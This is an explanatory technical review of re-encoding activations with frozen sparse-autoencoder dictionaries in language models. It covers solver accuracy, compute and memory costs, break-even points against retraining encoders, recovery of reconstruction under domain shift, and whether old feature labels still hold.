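The best dictionary does not always come from an SAE with a high L0. The gated SAE paper found that the best gated dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20, performed about as well as the best standard one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99. The paper suggests that the high L0 for standard SAEs could be an artefact of their many barely active features.

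### Orthogonal matching pursuit on trained dictionaries

A newer comparison provides exact error figures, again on held-out text from the training distribution. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and 64 active per token. An expander SAE saves storage by letting each atom have only a few non-zero entries, at positions fixed before training. Mendoza-Smith froze the decoders and compared the trained encoders with OMP. The error here is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, without squaring:

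| Non-zero entries per atom | Trained encoder | OMP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.533 | 0.452 |
| 50 | 0.485 | 0.390 |
| 200 | 0.415 | 0.344 |
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 0.343 | 0.270 |

For the ordinary SAE, OMP lowers the error by 21%. The square of the error, which is on the same scale as unexplained variance, falls by nearly 40%, from about 0.118 to about 0.073.

This probably overstates the gain for a well-trained public SAE. Mendoza-Smith trained on only 200,000 tokens, whereas DeepMind's gated SAE experiments used hundreds of millions to billions of activations, and more data should produce a better encoder. The OMP refit also allowed negative coefficients, which the encoders did not produce in practice.

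Most of OMP's improvement over the encoder comes from choosing atoms one after another. A variant that chose all 64 atoms at once from their inner products with the activation, then refitted the coefficients, had an error of 0.546 with seven non-zero entries per atom. The encoder's error on the same hardware was 0.570 and full OMP's was 0.458, so the refit alone achieved only about a fifth of the improvement. Choosing four atoms per round instead of one gave 0.465, which is nearly all the improvement in a quarter of the rounds. Atoms this sparse seldom overlap, however, so choosing several at a time may work less well with an ordinary dictionary.

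For the expander SAEs, Mendoza-Smith also tried normalised iterative hard thresholding and CoSaMP, two established algorithms that revise many atoms at once. Both did better than the encoder but worse than OMP, although they usually do well on idealised problems. Mendoza-Smith's explanation is that real activations are not exactly sparse in the learned dictionary, and that OMP copes better with this because it adds one atom at a time. The comparison did not include FISTA.

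In larger models, the gains in loss recovered varied with the quality of the starting point. With seven non-zero entries per atom, OMP raised loss recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. With 102 entries, the gains were 0.014 on Qwen and 0.040 on Llama. For small ordinary SAEs with 816 atoms, the gain was 0.007 on both models. These SAEs had fewer atoms than the activations had dimensions, so their encoders had much less overlap to resolve than a typical SAE's.

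## What each method costs

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute up front, to collect activations and train, but very little for each token encoded afterwards. A per-input solver needs almost no preparation but repeats its search on every token. Which method uses less compute in total depends mainly on how many tokens there are to encode.

The compute per token depends on the size of the dictionary, not on the domain, so timings from other kinds of data still apply. The amount of training data a new encoder needs varies by domain and is much less certain.

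### Operations per token

For example, an SAE with 16,384 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, has a dictionary of 16,384 × 2,304 = 37.7 million entries. One encoder pass multiplies an activation vector by a matrix of this size, which takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 75.5 million operations.

Plain matching pursuit compares every atom with the residual at each step, so 50 steps take 50 × 75.5 million = 3.8 billion operations. Each FISTA iteration uses the dictionary twice, once to reconstruct the activation and once to compare the atoms with the residual. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 200 iterations for a dictionary of this size on this model, which takes 200 × 2 × 75.5 million = 30.2 billion operations.

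The language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 2.6 billion = 5.2 billion operations. The encoder adds 1.5% to that and plain matching pursuit adds 73%, while FISTA alone uses nearly six times as much compute as the model.

Implementation details can change these figures several-fold. Google DeepMind's gradient pursuit code does three full multiplications per step, or 11.3 billion operations for 50 steps. Two of the three involve only the atoms chosen so far, so a sparse version would need little more computation than matching pursuit. The team kept the full version because accelerators handle dense multiplication much better than sparse.

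### Precomputing the inner products

Because the dictionary $D$ is frozen, the inner products of all pairs of atoms need to be computed only once. They form the matrix $G = D^\top D$, which has 16,384² ≈ 268 million entries. Computing it takes about 1.2 trillion operations, as many as running Gemma on 240 tokens.

Matching pursuit benefits most. When it subtracts $a$ times atom $j$ from the residual $r$, the new inner products are

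$$D^\top (r - a\,d_j) = D^\top r - a\,G_j,$$

where $G_j$ is column $j$ of $G$. Each update takes 2 × 16,384 = 32,768 operations instead of 75.5 million. The first set of inner products still costs 75.5 million, but the next 50 updates add only 1.6 million, and finding the largest value each time adds 0.8 million. The total is about 78 million, barely more than one encoder pass.

OMP and gradient pursuit change all the chosen coefficients at every step, so each step uses one column for each atom chosen so far. Over 50 steps, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 column updates, or 42 million operations, bringing the total to about 117 million. OMP's small least-squares problems add little arithmetic.

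Precomputing $G$ increases the computation in each FISTA iteration when $n > 2d$, where $n$ is the number of atoms and $d$ is the number of dimensions. An iteration with $G$ multiplies once by a matrix of $n^2$ entries instead of twice by a matrix of $nd$ entries. Here, that raises the operations per iteration from 151 million to 537 million. Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend precomputing because it reduces an iteration to one multiplication and a threshold, but for wide dictionaries that multiplication takes more operations than the two it replaces. A sparse implementation that reads only the columns of active atoms would avoid the problem, but its memory access would be irregular.

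| Method | Operations per token | Compared with one encoder pass |
|---|---|---|
| Old or retrained linear encoder | 75.5 million | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, precomputed | 78 million | 1.03 |
| Encoder plus least-squares refit of 50 atoms | about 82 million | 1.1 |
| OMP or gradient pursuit, 50 steps, precomputed | 117 million | 1.6 |
| Perceptron encoder, 8,192 hidden units | 306 million | 4 |
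| LISTA with the frozen decoder, 10–20 layers | 1.5–3.0 billion | 20–40 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, plain | 3.8 billion | 50 |
| FISTA, 200 iterations, plain | 30.2 billion | 400 |
| FISTA, 200 iterations, precomputed | 107 billion | 1,420 |

Starting FISTA from the encoder's code can save iterations if that code is a good first guess, as *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) notes. In the synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, this starting point made no difference after 100 iterations. With 10 or fewer, it helped TopK SAEs modestly and the others hardly at all.

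### Memory and batching

Storing the precomputed $G$ in 32-bit numbers takes 1.07 GB here, compared with 0.15 GB for the dictionary. Doubling the number of atoms quadruples the size of $G$, so 65,536 atoms need 17 GB and 131,072 need 69 GB. Beyond that point, $G$ may not fit on one accelerator, and computing each column when it is needed takes as much computation as a plain matching-pursuit step.

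Solvers also need working memory for each token. *A Practical GPU-Accelerated Implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Lubonja, Præsius and Tran, 2024) compares two versions of OMP. The faster one stores a value for every atom at every step. With 50 steps and 16,384 atoms, that is 819,200 numbers, or 3.3 MB per token, so a batch of 5,000 tokens would take 16 GB. The simpler version stores mainly the chosen atoms and would take about 2.6 GB for the same batch.

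Large batches reduce the time per token. To process a single token, a processor has to read the whole dictionary from memory and does only two operations per entry. With 1,000 tokens in the batch, it can use the same read for all of them. A greedy solver has to run its steps in sequence, but it can run each step on thousands of tokens at once. In tests by Lubonja and colleagues, batching made OMP 4 to 750 times faster, depending on the problem and the hardware.

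Precomputing the inner products gave a further speed-up of only one to two times, far less than expected from the operation counts. This is partly because the simpler version uses $G$ only for the least-squares step and still compares every atom with the residual. But on a large problem, those comparisons took 26% of its running time, while solving the least-squares systems took 66%. Small matrix solves involve little arithmetic but a lot of waiting, so operation counts understate their running time.

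### Published running times

The most useful published speeds for OMP come from Lubonja and colleagues, who tested a dictionary of 2,048 atoms in 512 dimensions with 64 non-zero coefficients. Their version encoded 28,336 signals per second on one recent Nvidia GPU, compared with 2,359 for the best existing CPU library and 207 for scikit-learn, the standard Python implementation. At those rates, 100 million tokens would take about an hour on the GPU and five and a half days with scikit-learn. This weakens the older objection that OMP runs poorly on accelerators, since their version replaces most of the awkward matrix solves with multiplications.

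The largest test had 8,192 atoms, so the Gemma dictionary is larger than any tested. It needs about 11 times as many operations per token. If time grows in proportion, the same GPU would encode roughly 2,500 tokens per second, taking seven minutes for a million tokens and nearly five days for a billion. This is a rough guess. The software also allows negative coefficients, and ruling them out would slow it down.

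Running times for FISTA are harder to apply here. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report up to 6,000 seconds on their largest synthetic problems, but that includes learning the dictionary, a step that a frozen decoder makes unnecessary. They found that running time was not an obstacle on real language-model activations.

### Training budgets

Freezing the decoder reduces training compute by only about 23%. By O'Neill and colleagues' formulas, a training step takes about $13nd$ operations per token when the dictionary is learned and $10nd$ when it is fixed. For the Gemma SAE, this is a drop from 491 million operations per token to 377 million. The saving is small because gradients still pass through a frozen decoder, so freezing only avoids computing the decoder's own update and rescaling its atoms.

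Most of the computation happens in the language model, which must process each training token first. This takes 5.2 billion operations per token, bringing the total to 5.69 billion for full fine-tuning and 5.58 billion for encoder-only training, a saving of just 2% on the same data. If the SAE reads a middle layer and the model can stop there, the saving is about 4%. The saving in time may differ, because data handling also takes time. Google DeepMind found that its data pipeline took about as long as the SAE's gradient steps, in which case a 23% saving on the steps would shorten training by about 12%. Freezing the decoder also saves about 450 MB of memory that its gradients and optimiser state would otherwise use.

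The larger reduction in training comes from starting with a trained SAE, whether or not the decoder is frozen. In a 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning the base model's SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model gave about the same reconstruction quality as training a new one on 800 million tokens, which is 160 times as much data. But the experiment also fine-tuned the decoder, and it changed the model rather than the domain, using general web text throughout. The old SAE already worked well except on the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large norms. A domain that the old encoder handles badly may well need more than 5 million tokens, perhaps closer to the 200 million that Koriagin and colleagues needed for their second SAE.

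Estimates of how many tokens are needed to train a sparse autoencoder from scratch vary widely. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) gives a range of hundreds of millions to billions. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives tens of millions for smaller models and billions for the largest. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. This took six hours on ten eight-GPU machines, each processing 14,000 tokens per second, and the compressed activations filled about 33 TB. At the same speed, one machine would collect 5 million activations in six minutes and 800 million in 16 hours.

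A small run also needs less storage. At 16 bits per entry, a Gemma activation takes 4.6 KB, so 5 million take 23 GB and 800 million take 3.7 TB. A 23 GB set is easy to keep and reuse, so trying ten training configurations doesn't require running the language model ten times.

Leask and colleagues build a new dictionary directly from activations, using about 1% of the data and time of SAE training. They repeatedly add the activations that matching pursuit reconstructs worst with the dictionary so far. On Pythia models, the dictionary increased prediction loss about as much as an SAE or slightly more, but on Gemma-2 the increase was much larger than an SAE's. These tests did not involve a domain shift. The method does not keep the old atoms, and although it reduces the compute needed for setup, encoding takes no less compute because matching pursuit still runs on every token.

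### When a new encoder pays for itself

Suppose training uses $T$ tokens. Let $c_{\text{model}}$ be the cost of running the language model on a token, $c_{\text{train}}$ the cost of training the encoder on it, and $c_{\text{solver}}$ and $c_{\text{enc}}$ the costs of encoding a token each way. Training costs $T(c_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{train}})$, and afterwards each encoded token saves $c_{\text{solver}} - c_{\text{enc}}$. The new encoder becomes cheaper after

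$$N^* = \frac{T\,(c_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{train}})}{c_{\text{solver}} - c_{\text{enc}}}$$

tokens. Running the language model on the tokens to be encoded costs the same either way and cancels out. With the Mistral budget of $T$ = 5 million and the Gemma costs, the numerator is 5 million × 5.58 billion operations, which gives:

| Solver | Break-even |
|---|---|
| FISTA, 200 iterations, plain | 0.9 million tokens |
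| Matching pursuit, 50 steps, plain | 7.5 million tokens |
| OMP or gradient pursuit, 50 steps, precomputed | 670 million tokens |

The break-even point is proportional to $T$, so every figure is 40 times as high for a domain that needs 200 million training tokens. Reusing activations from an earlier test lowers the break-even point because it removes $c_{\text{model}}$ from the calculation. For plain matching pursuit, the drop is from 7.5 million tokens to about half a million. Running ten training configurations on one stored set of activations raises the figures by only about 60%.

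Training the encoder to imitate FISTA requires running FISTA on every training token. This raises the break-even point against using FISTA directly from 0.9 million tokens to about 6 million, which is still small for a text corpus.

The 670 million figure is probably far too high, because it assumes all operations run equally fast. Suppose collecting the activations and training the encoder take an hour on one GPU. At 2,500 tokens per second, OMP would encode 9 million tokens in that hour, and beyond that the encoder would be quicker. For a large job, it is worth timing both on a few thousand tokens before choosing. The calculation also assumes both sets of codes are equally good, and a solver may be worth the extra compute if its codes are clearly better.

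### Matching methods to uses

An audit of a few thousand documents is rarely large enough for retraining an encoder to save compute, so a solver is the natural choice. For a large feature database, a retrained encoder takes less compute than a solver, and refitting its coefficients by least squares improves them while adding about 8% more arithmetic. Storing 50 coefficients and their positions takes about 200 bytes per token, so the codes for a billion tokens take about 200 GB.

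Live monitoring is limited by delay as well as by total compute. A model generates text one token at a time for each user, so there are fewer tokens to batch. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) notes that matching pursuit needs $k$ encoder passes in series, while scoring all the atoms once takes no more compute than a TopK SAE. Precomputing greatly reduces the compute for each pass but leaves 50 steps that must run in sequence.

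| Use | Tokens to encode | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off audit | Up to a few million | OMP or gradient pursuit with precomputed inner products | Minutes to an hour or so of GPU time, no training |
| Large feature database | Hundreds of millions or more | Retrained encoder with a least-squares refit, and a solver on a sample as a check | Collecting activations and training once |
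| Live monitoring | A continuous stream | Recalibrated or retrained linear encoder, or a perceptron if the delay allows | 1.5% of the model's own compute, or 6% for the perceptron |

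## How much reconstruction is recovered compared with full retraining

Calculating the recovery fraction requires the reconstruction errors of the old SAE, the frozen-decoder method and the retrained SAE on the same new domain at the same L0. No known study reports all three, let alone for both a new encoder and a per-input solver. It is therefore unknown how much of retraining's benefit re-encoding would keep on, for example, chemistry papers.

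The evidence is partial. Studies of real domains show how much retraining helps, but they don't test a frozen decoder. The most thorough test of a solver on frozen dictionaries uses a synthetic shift and scores the codes rather than the reconstructions. For driving models, encoder-only training has been compared with training all parameters, but without a change of domain.

### What retraining gains on real domains

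Koriagin and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after figures. They fine-tuned their whole SAE on a billion tokens from each of three domains, starting from the old weights. The table gives unexplained variance, with L0 in brackets:

| Domain | Old SAE | After full fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations debates | 0.307 (56) | 0.150 (50) | 0.157 |
| Chemistry | 0.429 (47) | 0.163 (50) | 0.266 |
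| Russian | 0.545 (57) | 0.171 (50) | 0.374 |

The last column is the denominator of the recovery fraction, with full fine-tuning used as a proxy for retraining from scratch. L0 is close but not equal. Matching it would make the reduction slightly larger on the debates and on Russian, where the fine-tuned SAE did better with fewer atoms, and slightly smaller on chemistry.

Fine-tuning took the error on all three domains well below the 0.281 that the old SAE leaves on general text, so some of the gain looks like specialisation rather than repair. On the debates, a reduction of 0.026 would bring the error back to the general-text level, and the other 0.131 comes from fitting a narrow domain more closely than the old SAE fitted general text. On Russian, 0.264 of the 0.374 reduction would count as repair. This split is rough, because unexplained variance also depends on how much the activations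 vary in each domain. It matters for a frozen decoder because a new encoder could plausibly undo damage from the shift, whereas specialising usually requires changing the decoder's atoms as well.

The amount of reconstruction there is to recover also depends on the SAE. The same researchers tested a public SAE from Llama Scope, a collection for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It left 0.328 of the variance unexplained on general text and 0.343 on Russian, so it reconstructed Russian almost as well as general text. It did worse on chemistry, leaving 0.449 unexplained. A recovery fraction measured with one SAE may therefore be a poor guide to another's, even on identical text.

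The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues, with dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million atoms, are the best example of training from scratch. Their 15–20% advantage over Gemma Scope held across all values of L0, so extra active atoms can't account for it. The scale factor that minimises the error was close to 1 for both sets of SAEs, so shrinkage can't explain the advantage either, and rescaling Gemma Scope's reconstructions as a whole would recover almost nothing.

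They also fitted linear maps from the activations to each SAE's error. For Gemma-2-9B, these maps predicted Gemma Scope's error on medical text better than they predicted the medical SAEs' error. This suggests that Gemma Scope's dictionary lacks atoms for some medical concepts, but its encoder could also be at fault. Ruling that out would require running a solver on the same dictionary.

This benchmark may slightly overstate the gain from retraining. About 183,000 of the 195,000 medical examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put every example into the same format. Unlike Gemma Scope, the medical SAEs were trained on that format, so part of the gain may come from adapting to exam questions in general rather than to medicine.

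### How good the new codes would have to be

The figures for the three text domains show how much a frozen-decoder method would have to achieve. If it removes a share $c$ of the old SAE's error, its recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{c\,E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{full}}}.$$

For chemistry, a method that removed 20% of the error would lower it by 0.086 and recover 0.086/0.266, or about a third, of the gain from fine-tuning. Other values of $c$ give:

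| Share of the old error removed | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Matching full fine-tuning would mean removing 51% of the error on the debates, 62% on chemistry and 69% on Russian.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the realistic value of $c$ is uncertain. The nearly 40% that orthogonal matching pursuit removed in Mendoza-Smith's experiment is probably too high for a well-trained SAE, even on the original training distribution. A change of domain could raise or lower $c$. It may make the old encoder worse, which leaves more error for the solver to correct, or it may introduce concepts that have no atom, which cause error the solver can't correct with the same number of atoms.

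A solver could also improve the fine-tuned SAE's codes, and the fractions in the table would then be too high for comparing the two dictionaries.

### Keeping the old atoms and adding new ones

Two methods tested by Koriagin and colleagues keep every old atom and add 1,024 new ones. One trains a small second SAE on the old SAE's errors. The other adds the new atoms to the old SAE and trains only them. Both show how much reconstruction can be recovered without changing the old atoms, though neither is re-encoding, since the dictionary grows.

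The second SAE achieved 52% of full fine-tuning's error reduction on the debates, 55% on chemistry and 72% on Russian. Adding atoms to the old SAE achieved 52%, 58% and 76%. Both methods used more active atoms than the fine-tuned SAE, which had an L0 of 50. L0 was 52 to 62 with the second SAE and 56 to 71 with the extended SAE, so the percentages would be lower at equal L0.

Letting the second SAE use more atoms closed only part of the remaining gap. When the researchers let it use about 50 atoms per token instead of five, the error on the debates fell from 0.226 to 0.202, and total L0 rose to 106. The fine-tuned SAE reached an error of 0.150 with an L0 of 50. Fine-tuning must therefore have improved how the SAE handled material that the old atoms already covered, by adjusting those atoms, their coefficients or both.

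Re-encoding could supply the improved coefficients. One experiment would be to retrain the old encoder, or run a solver on the old dictionary, before training a second SAE on the remaining error. The second SAE would no longer use atoms for concepts that the old dictionary can represent but the old encoder missed.

### A solver on frozen dictionaries under a synthetic shift

Barin-Pacela and colleagues come closest to testing re-encoding directly. They built artificial activations by adding up known concept directions, usually with ten concepts active at random strengths between 0 and 1. When concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the concept list in training and from the second half in the test. Training examples without concept 1 drew on the whole list, so the test contained new combinations of concepts but no new directions.

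The researchers computed codes for the test activations in three ways: with each SAE's own encoder, with FISTA on its frozen decoder starting from zero (a cold start), and with FISTA on the same decoder starting from the encoder's code (a warm start). The score is the average correlation between matched features and true concepts, so a score of 1 means that the codes match the true concepts apart from order and scale. All three methods scored about 0.15–0.4, while FISTA with a separately learned dictionary scored about 0.75–0.95.

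The separate dictionary came from classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms. It was trained on the same kind of data as the SAEs, without the withheld combinations, so it is not an example of retraining on the new domain. Its high score shows that the training data was enough to find good directions. The true directions were also the same in training and testing, so the shift can't have made the SAEs' atoms obsolete. Most of the SAEs had learned poor dictionaries during training. In related tests on familiar combinations, SAE codes also levelled off at scores of only 0.2–0.5.

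Several checks support this explanation. With 100 concepts, the classically learned atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true directions, while the SAEs' atoms generally levelled off at a lower similarity. The SAEs' atoms were about the right length, and correcting their lengths exactly did not improve the codes. The error was in their directions, which changing the coefficients cannot correct.

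TopK was the exception. With 100 concepts, 90% of its atoms were close to a true direction, and FISTA on its frozen dictionary scored about 0.87 on the withheld combinations. Further dictionary learning from that starting point raised the score only to 0.94. In a separate experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's own codes levelled off at about 0.35–0.45, even on familiar combinations. The two experiments don't match exactly, but they suggest that FISTA roughly doubled the agreement with the true concepts, and that re-encoding may work very well when the dictionary is good.

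It is less clear whether this holds for larger problems. According to the paper's text, TopK's advantage disappeared at scale, and with 5,000 concepts only about 3% of the atoms its encoder chose were correct. But a caption in the appendix reports that TopK's atoms kept a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size.

The paper's main text says that replacing the encoder "does not close the gap", while its appendix says that the frozen-decoder methods consistently improved on the SAEs' own codes, most of all on the withheld combinations. These statements are compatible if the improvement is small compared with the gap. The solver's benefit also depends on the measure. The solver did not consistently improve the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes, but it made the best single feature modestly better at detecting concept 1 for TopK and JumpReLU.

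The choice of penalty explains some of the weak results. The main comparison used FISTA with a penalty of 0.1. When the researchers varied the penalty from 0.001 to 2, the frozen dictionaries did best at about 0.5 for most kinds of SAE. With a better penalty and 5,000 concepts, replacing the encoder with the solver could raise the score for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to about 0.4. The true dictionary scored about 0.95, so the solver closed roughly a fifth of the gap between the encoder and the true dictionary.

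The true dictionary is a demanding standard, though. With 5,000 concepts, classical dictionary learning also failed to find the right directions, and its codes scored about the same as the SAEs'. In that setting, a well-tuned solver on the old dictionary may have done as well as any available method, even though it fell far short of the true dictionary.

A smaller experiment in the same paper, using three concepts in two dimensions, tested a stronger encoder with one pair withheld from training. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery nearly perfect on familiar pairs, but on the withheld pair, the encoder encoded every activation using combinations from training. This suggests that a stronger encoder trained only on old data may not cope with a new domain. The experiment doesn't rule out retraining the encoder on the new domain, since it would then be trained on the new combinations.

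These scores measure agreement with true concepts, so they cannot be converted into the fraction of reconstruction recovered. Reconstruction can behave quite differently from that agreement, as it did in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues. A solver using a poor dictionary could therefore lower reconstruction error considerably while barely improving agreement with the true concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on codes from real language models, using eight text datasets. This experiment did not involve re-encoding, because FISTA used a classically learned dictionary instead of a frozen SAE dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with the FISTA codes, 94.6% with a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% with the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the differences were under 0.2 percentage points. No combinations of concepts were held out, and the results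 don't separate the effect of the solver from that of the dictionary.

### What an almost unchanged encoder implies

If full fine-tuning improves an SAE by changing its encoder, then training the encoder alone should achieve much of the same gain. A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B suggests otherwise. It compared three ways of adapting a general-purpose SAE to textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with between 1 and 10 million tokens per subject:

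- fine-tuning the whole SAE;
- training a new SAE from scratch with an eighth as many atoms;
- training a second SAE of the same small size on the general SAE's errors.

Fine-tuning and training from scratch restored slightly more of the language model's performance than adding a second SAE. But the fine-tuned features were nearly identical to the old ones. Encoder directions hardly moved, and decoder directions only a little more. The features still fired about as often on general web text, and the same passages activated them most strongly. The results are curves of loss recovered against L0 and include no frozen-decoder method, so they don't give a recovery fraction.

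The simplest interpretation is that small changes to the decoder produced most of the improvement, which would leave little for encoder-only training to recover. But encoders with similar directions can still produce different codes. Suppose an encoder row has length 1 and the new domain's mean activation has length 20. If the two are perpendicular, tilting the row by 0.05 towards the mean raises the pre-activation by 1 on every token. That could be enough to switch the feature on, even though the row's cosine similarity with its old direction would still be 0.999. Cosine similarity also ignores changes to biases and thresholds.

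Short training may also explain why the encoder did not change. Koriagin and colleagues used at least 100 times as many tokens per domain, and their encoder clearly changed. The decoder does not affect which features fire, so the rise in L0 on general text after they fine-tuned on chemistry must have come from the encoder's weights, biases or thresholds.

Another baseline shows that the useful changes were spread over many features. It took the 1,024 features that full fine-tuning had changed most and inserted them into the old SAE. This achieved only 6% of the fine-tuning gain on the debates, 7% on chemistry and 13% on Russian. These percentages probably understate the features' importance, because the features may not work well outside the SAE they were tuned with. Even so, replacing a few badly fitting features does not look like a substitute for adjusting the whole SAE.

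A test that takes little compute would show how much of the gain comes from the encoder. After full fine-tuning, one can pair the new encoder with the old decoder, and the old encoder with the new decoder, and measure each hybrid's error on the new domain. If the new encoder does well with the old decoder, encoder-only training should do at least as well, because it would optimise the encoder for that decoder. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because the new encoder had adapted to decoder atoms that changed during fine-tuning.

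### Encoder-only training in driving models

Tao and colleagues compared encoder-only with all-parameter training directly, though on a relative of the SAE and without a new domain. The original training of their driving-model method had left its first guess at the code, before the residual correction, very inaccurate. They trained the method further in three ways, each time adding a loss on the first guess. The table gives the resulting changes in squared error:

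| Parameters trained | First guess | Final reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder side only | −30.2% | +2.5% |
| Encoder side only, also imitating the original final output | −30.7% | +3.2% |
| All parameters | −57.7% | +9.0% |

The final reconstruction, which is the output the method uses, got worse in all three cases, and it worsened most when the decoder could change too. The first guess improved in all three, and by that measure encoder-only training achieved about half the improvement of all-parameter training.

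The rise in final error is not very surprising, because the original training had already minimised that error on 68,538 scenes, while the further training used only 512 and optimised for two goals at once. The further training also used the same collection of driving recordings, with separate drives for testing, so there was no domain shift to correct. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how encoder-only training would perform on new data.

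The recovery fraction is misleading for the final reconstruction because both methods increased the error, encoder-only training by less. The formula gives 2.5/9.0, or about 0.27, which wrongly suggests that encoder-only training recovered a quarter of an improvement. For the first guess, both methods reduced the error, and the fraction is 0.52. However, encoder-only training gave the loss on the first guess four times as much weight, so the two methods are not directly comparable.

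The first guess was also unusually poor, with an error of about twice the variance on a smaller set of test scenes. If the larger set was similar, a 30% reduction would leave the error at about 1.5 times the variance, still worse than always predicting the mean. An ordinary SAE encoder starts with a much lower error, so it has less room to improve.

The researchers did the extra training for a different reason, to make the features agree better with labelled road scenes. Encoder-only training raised their overall index of agreement from 0.589 to 0.594, while all-parameter training lowered it to 0.583. These differences are small and come from one training run per method and 66 test images, but they do show that the method with the best first guess need not have the most useful features.

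### Freezing the encoder instead

When data from the new domain are scarce, one can also freeze the encoder and adapt the decoder instead. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, did this to make image generators produce fewer unsafe images. Their SAEs reconstruct the difference between a model's activations on a safe prompt and on a harmful version of the same prompt. They trained the SAEs on six kinds of harmful content, such as violence and self-harm. To limit overfitting, they then froze the encoder while adapting the decoder to sexual content with a few examples.

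The benefit of adapting the decoder depended on where the SAE was used in the image generator. In FLUX.1 Dev, 16.5% of images from the sexual-content prompts were unsafe without intervention. Using an SAE in the blocks where text and image information first mix lowered this only to 16.2%, but adapting its decoder lowered it to 11.8%. The rate across all seven categories fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. In later blocks, adapting the decoder lowered the rate for sexual content from 15.9% to 14.7% but raised the overall rate from 21.8% to 24.4%. In the text encoder, it lowered the rate for sexual content by one percentage point and raised the overall rate slightly.

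These are rates of unsafe images, so reconstruction error can't be reliably inferred from them. The position-by-position results also don't include encoder-only training, so they can't show that adapting the decoder was better than adapting the encoder. They show that a decoder fitted to a few examples can transfer usefully to a real new category of content, but that the same adaptation can do harm elsewhere in the model.

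Decoder-only adaptation is a practical comparison for re-encoding because, with the codes fixed, finding the decoder that minimises squared error is a linear regression, which is easier than training an encoder. Fixing the codes also keeps L0 exactly the same. However, adapting the decoder changes the atoms, so any steering direction taken from the old dictionary would need retesting.

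## Whether the new codes can still be interpreted

A frozen atom keeps its direction, but its old label may not fit the new codes, because labels usually summarise the passages where the old encoder activated the atom most strongly. Nobody appears to have scored old labels on a real new domain after re-encoding, so the evidence has to be extrapolated, mostly from the original training distribution.

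### What a label describes

Suppose the dictionary has an atom for drug names but none for solvents. On chemistry papers, a solver may combine the drug atom with a few others to approximate the missing solvent direction, because the sum fits the activation. The drug atom is then active on "toluene", and anyone reading the codes with the old labels would conclude that the paper discusses drugs. The old encoder might have left the drug atom inactive, which would increase the reconstruction error but keep the atom's label more accurate.

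Re-encoding can also make a feature more specific than its label. Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an inner product of 0.6, and an activation contains only the second, with strength 2. An encoder that projects onto each atom gives the first a coefficient of 1.2, so the first atom's label would be based partly on passages that are really about the second. A solver sets that coefficient to zero. The old label is then too broad, and relabelling would make it more precise.

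A feature's label can fail on new data even when the encoder stays the same. In Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, the passages that activated one feature most strongly suggested that it responded to repeated phrases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same feature fired most strongly on the correct answer about 56% of the time, so it could be labelled "correct answer". But features from the same analysis were much weaker predictors of the correct answer on TruthfulQA, another set of questions.

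Part of the evidence behind some labels carries over to the new domain. O'Neill and colleagues labelled GPT-2 features by giving a labelling model each feature's strongest examples, along with the ten words whose scores the feature's atom raises most and the ten it lowers most. These words are found by multiplying the atom by the language model's output matrix. The calculation doesn't use the encoder or depend on the domain, so a frozen atom keeps the same list. It also leaves out what later layers do with the atom, so the list is more informative near the end of the model.

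### Where the old and new codes agree

Only the Google DeepMind comparison mentioned earlier directly compares an encoder's features with a solver's on the same trained dictionary. Lewis Smith took an SAE with an L0 of about 40, set gradient pursuit to the same L0, and plotted the two methods' activations of one interpretable feature against each other. Strong activations agreed, but weak ones were barely correlated. The two methods also often chose different features. Smith read through the activations of a few features and found no obvious difference in interpretability.

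This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one plotted feature and a few inspected by hand, all on familiar text. Smith didn't know whether the weak activations were mostly noise, in which case the disagreement would hardly matter, or whether the two methods detect weak but real features differently. The team declined to recommend gradient pursuit as a drop-in replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study.

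How much the weak activations matter depends on the use. The clearest examples of a concept are mostly strong activations, where the methods agree. But if a feature fires strongly on 100 tokens and weakly on 900, weak activations make up 90% of the count of how often it fires. Comparing feature frequencies between domains, one of the main reasons to freeze a decoder, therefore relies on the activations that are least stable under re-encoding.

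More activations may fall in the weak range in a new domain. For example, a feature for legal contracts might fire strongly on contracts in the training data but only weakly on insurance forms. If so, agreement measured on general text would overstate agreement in the new domain.

### Features the model may not use

Anthropic's researchers preferred SAEs to more powerful dictionary-learning methods partly because they worried that these might find features the network does not use. A transformer layer processes its input with matrix multiplications and simple nonlinearities. It seems implausible that the layer runs an iterative search to identify features, so a feature that only such a search can detect may play no part in the model's computation.

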